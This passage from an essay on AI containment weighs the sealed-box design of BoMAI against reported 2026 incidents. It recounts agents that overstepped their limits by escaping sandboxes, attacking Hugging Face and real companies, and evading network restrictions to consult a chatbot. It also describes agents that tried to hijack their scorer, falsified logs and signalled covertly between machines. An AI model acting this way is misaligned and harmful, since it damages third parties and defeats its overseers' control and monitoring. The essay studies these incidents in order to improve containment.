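
### What the box costs in usefulness

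During an episode, BoMAI cannot search the web, use outside tools or check a live price. The operator can bring documents in, but they may be out of date by the time he leaves. A commenter worried that a sealed agent might recommend wind farms without foreseeing that they would kill birds and let pests multiply, and could not then correct its advice. BoMAI could correct the advice in a later episode if an operator reported the result, but the wind farms might already be built by then.

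The operator can reward only what he can judge before he leaves. Cohen imagined a cancer researcher who goes in, asks for a proposal, tests it outside and returns with the results. If each test took two years, ten rounds would take twenty years. Wei Dai suggested longer episodes in which several people evaluate the answer together. This would make harder questions possible, but it would also give signals more time to leak and the agent more time to manipulate the evaluators.

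Christiano thought that anyone who relied on such a system in a complicated world would quickly fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions. The commenter who gave the wind-farm example thought that owners of a sealed agent would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run it continuously in the real world, because a sealed agent can give bad advice. Cohen answered that operators would keep the safety measures if they believed humanity would otherwise be wiped out. But the commenter also worried about rivalry between operators, for instance in China and the United States, and one side's belief in the danger does not stop the other from disabling its safety measures.

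## What do AI agents in use show about containment?

The agents that escaped their limits in 2026 were in a much weaker kind of box than BoMAI's, so none of the cases below tests a sealed room. Companies run AI agents in software sandboxes, which restrict the files, tools and network connections an agent can use. A sandbox often runs inside a virtual machine, software that imitates a separate computer, on a server that other programs share. The server usually stays on a network because the agent needs tools and the engineers need access. Whether the agent can reach the internet then depends on settings, and no physical barrier stops it if a setting is wrong.

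### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's controls failed to keep the agents off the internet or apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, as well as those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The setup lacked noninterference, both between the agents and towards the outside.

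METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. For the investigation, METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. The details favour METR's account. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, but they did not submit them because they expected the scorer to also check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong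 way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

This looks a lot like reward hijacking. Before the attack, most of the activity on the board went into swapping the practice target for an easier one, altering the records, and interfering with the grading. The agents turned to an outside company because they expected to learn something there that would improve their scores before their runs ended. BoMAI's walls are meant to prevent an agent from using the outside world to raise its score in this way. The case also supports Cohen and colleagues' concern about what an agent believes, since these agents were acting on a false belief about the scorer.

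But many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Honest work could not earn them any score, so any attack on the scorer that might succeed in time looks worthwhile. The incident does not show how often agents would do this when honest work can succeed. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. That is closer to the cooperation between episodes that a commenter feared for BoMAI. Cohen's answer concerned BoMAI's algorithm and does not cover trained networks like these.

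METR inferred the motives from the agents' written reasoning, and there was so much of it that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, the problem Babcock and colleagues warned about with agents that can edit their own logs.

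Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

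In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company temporarily stopped using its most advanced models for research that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

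### Targets that were supposed to be fictional

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test run with an outside partner and then gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, explains that the tests were supposed to take place in isolated environments with invented targets, but a misconfiguration meant the environments were not isolated. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how well a correctly built boundary would have held.

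Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected ones, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often a boundary fails, because the six runs belong to only three incidents and a single wrong setting can affect many runs. The delay in detection is more informative. As Lampson warned, a leak usually leaves no sign. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it in July, after another company's bad news prompted it to look.

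Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. This raises a problem for Chalmers's suggestion that early AI systems should live in virtual worlds. An agent that thinks everything it can reach is simulated has less reason to hold back, so its ignorance makes any hole in the virtual world more dangerous. BoMAI's incentive argument would not have helped much here, since the models were attacking what they took to be their assigned targets, but a wall that kept them from reaching real systems would have helped.

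Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and notified the organisations four days later. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, also records a temporary halt in training.

### A test with the internet switched on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, though no agent broke out. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times on several models and found that in 10 of the runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

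Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The only boundary between the agents and the public was the scope of the exercise, which worked only if the agents kept to it. They contacted real people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems, and left accounts and materials online that later agents could reuse. Restoring the hardware after every test, as Babcock and colleagues recommend, would not have removed what the agents had left on other people's machines.

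According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, none of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no real harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the runs covered seven models, and the totals do not show how often Mythos 5 behaves this way without the number of runs for each model. The runs were also hacking exercises, in which an agent that attacks things is partly doing what the testers asked.

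### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI's next disclosed failure happened in training, where an agent's score shapes how it behaves later. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, and it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

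When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to consult a public chatbot. It sent a test question and then 18 more, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked about ways to get further access to the web. The chatbot answers anyone, so the agent didn't have to persuade or bribe anybody to get help. The chatbot acted as an outside helper whose replies could have raised the agent's reward before the episode ended.

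OpenAI says its reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour. The argument for BoMAI assumes an agent that avoids whatever it expects to reduce its reward, but this agent did something its training penalised. It may have expected to escape the penalty, or the penalty may not yet have had time to take effect, since training discourages an action only after the agent has tried it. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes to train an agent not to breach its box, because the agent may have to attempt some breaches before it learns to stop.

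The monitoring worked better than the response. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent first reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

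OpenAI also found cases that the monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some, an attempt was judged to have failed partly because the agent had not obtained the information it wanted, even though its requests had reached outside services. This is the wrong test for a box, because a request carries information out even if it gets no useful reply, and noninterference forbids that.

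OpenAI stopped the run, decided not to resume training that model, and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and described its new arrangements on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access and practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. A passage quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* says the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This standard is much more demanding than assuming an agent will stay where it is put, and it resembles the one Cohen and colleagues apply to an operator who has changed sides.

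To test the boundary, OpenAI told teams of its strongest models to break out. According to its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. But they found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines, and agents on supposedly separate machines signaled to each other through the hardware. The claim about the internet is weaker than a claim that no route exists, because it relies on the monitors as well as the barrier.

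In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three layers of containment: sandboxes, virtual machines, and network barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also said the July incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. Cutting off a whole cluster is a step towards physical isolation, but still some way from a sealed room. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. It adds that Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.

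The practical objections are much the same as those Babcock and colleagues expected. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said in September that training needs many different tools and resources and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that separating data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they were. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. Under a later policy, OpenAI removed its models' access to the live internet without moving its staff, which partly meets his objection. But it did so by keeping some connections, whereas a box like BoMAI's would require people to go inside.

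### Containment in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI now uses safety cases to decide whether training and evaluation of its most advanced models can go ahead, and the evidence includes large-scale attacks by its own models.

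In the September incident, OpenAI could see immediately which of its two assumptions was false because it had written both down. But listing a barrier and a monitor side by side can make them look interchangeable. Suppose the barrier fails in one run in 1,000 and the monitor misses one failure in 20. If the two are independent, an undetected leak happens in one run in 20,000. The monitor detects the other 19 of every 20 leaks, but information still gets out until somebody stops the run.

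One improvement, based on BoMAI's rule about the door, could be for an alert to end the run immediately and set every remaining reward to zero, so that the agent could not profit from a leak after the monitor had noticed it. This would not bring back what had already leaked, and false alarms would spoil some runs, but it would not require killing anyone with explosives.

A safety case for BoMAI would have to include the limit on leakage through the walls, the order in which the episode ends and the door opens, and the Space Requirements Assumption. For the early episodes, it would have to rely mostly on the walls. Attacks by other AI systems could test the computer and its software, but they would be much less useful for testing the concrete walls unless those systems had access to a laboratory.

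### From software to a sealed room

Removing the network would have prevented the outside attacks in all four cases, which is the best argument for a physical box to be drawn from them. It would not prevent the kind of mistake behind the attacks, because someone still has to wire the door switch, set the pressure alarm and remember to remove the maintenance cable. Several of the failures involved a documented boundary with a gap in its implementation, and an engineer can leave the same kind of gap in a concrete shell.

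Thompson's and Layzell's experiments could not show whether an agent that plans would find unintended physical effects, but OpenAI's agents did find them in October, when they signalled between machines. The agents had instructions to look and an enormous amount of computing power, and they may have read about covert signalling through shared hardware, which is a long-established subject. The result therefore shows that current agents can find and use a known type of leak. We still don't know whether they could discover a type that no physicist has thought of.

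The incidents provide much less evidence about BoMAI's main claim, that an agent will not try to influence the outside world if doing so cannot raise its reward in time. In every case the agent could reach the outside world while it was still working, and nobody had designed these agents to be myopic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The attack on Hugging Face lasted days, which was ample time for outside actions to raise the agent's reward.

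Nobody has established to what extent training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced it. The answer matters for confinement because an agent that learned elsewhere to look for ways around its limits might keep doing so inside the box, and BoMAI's theorem covers only an agent that starts with the prior Cohen and colleagues chose.
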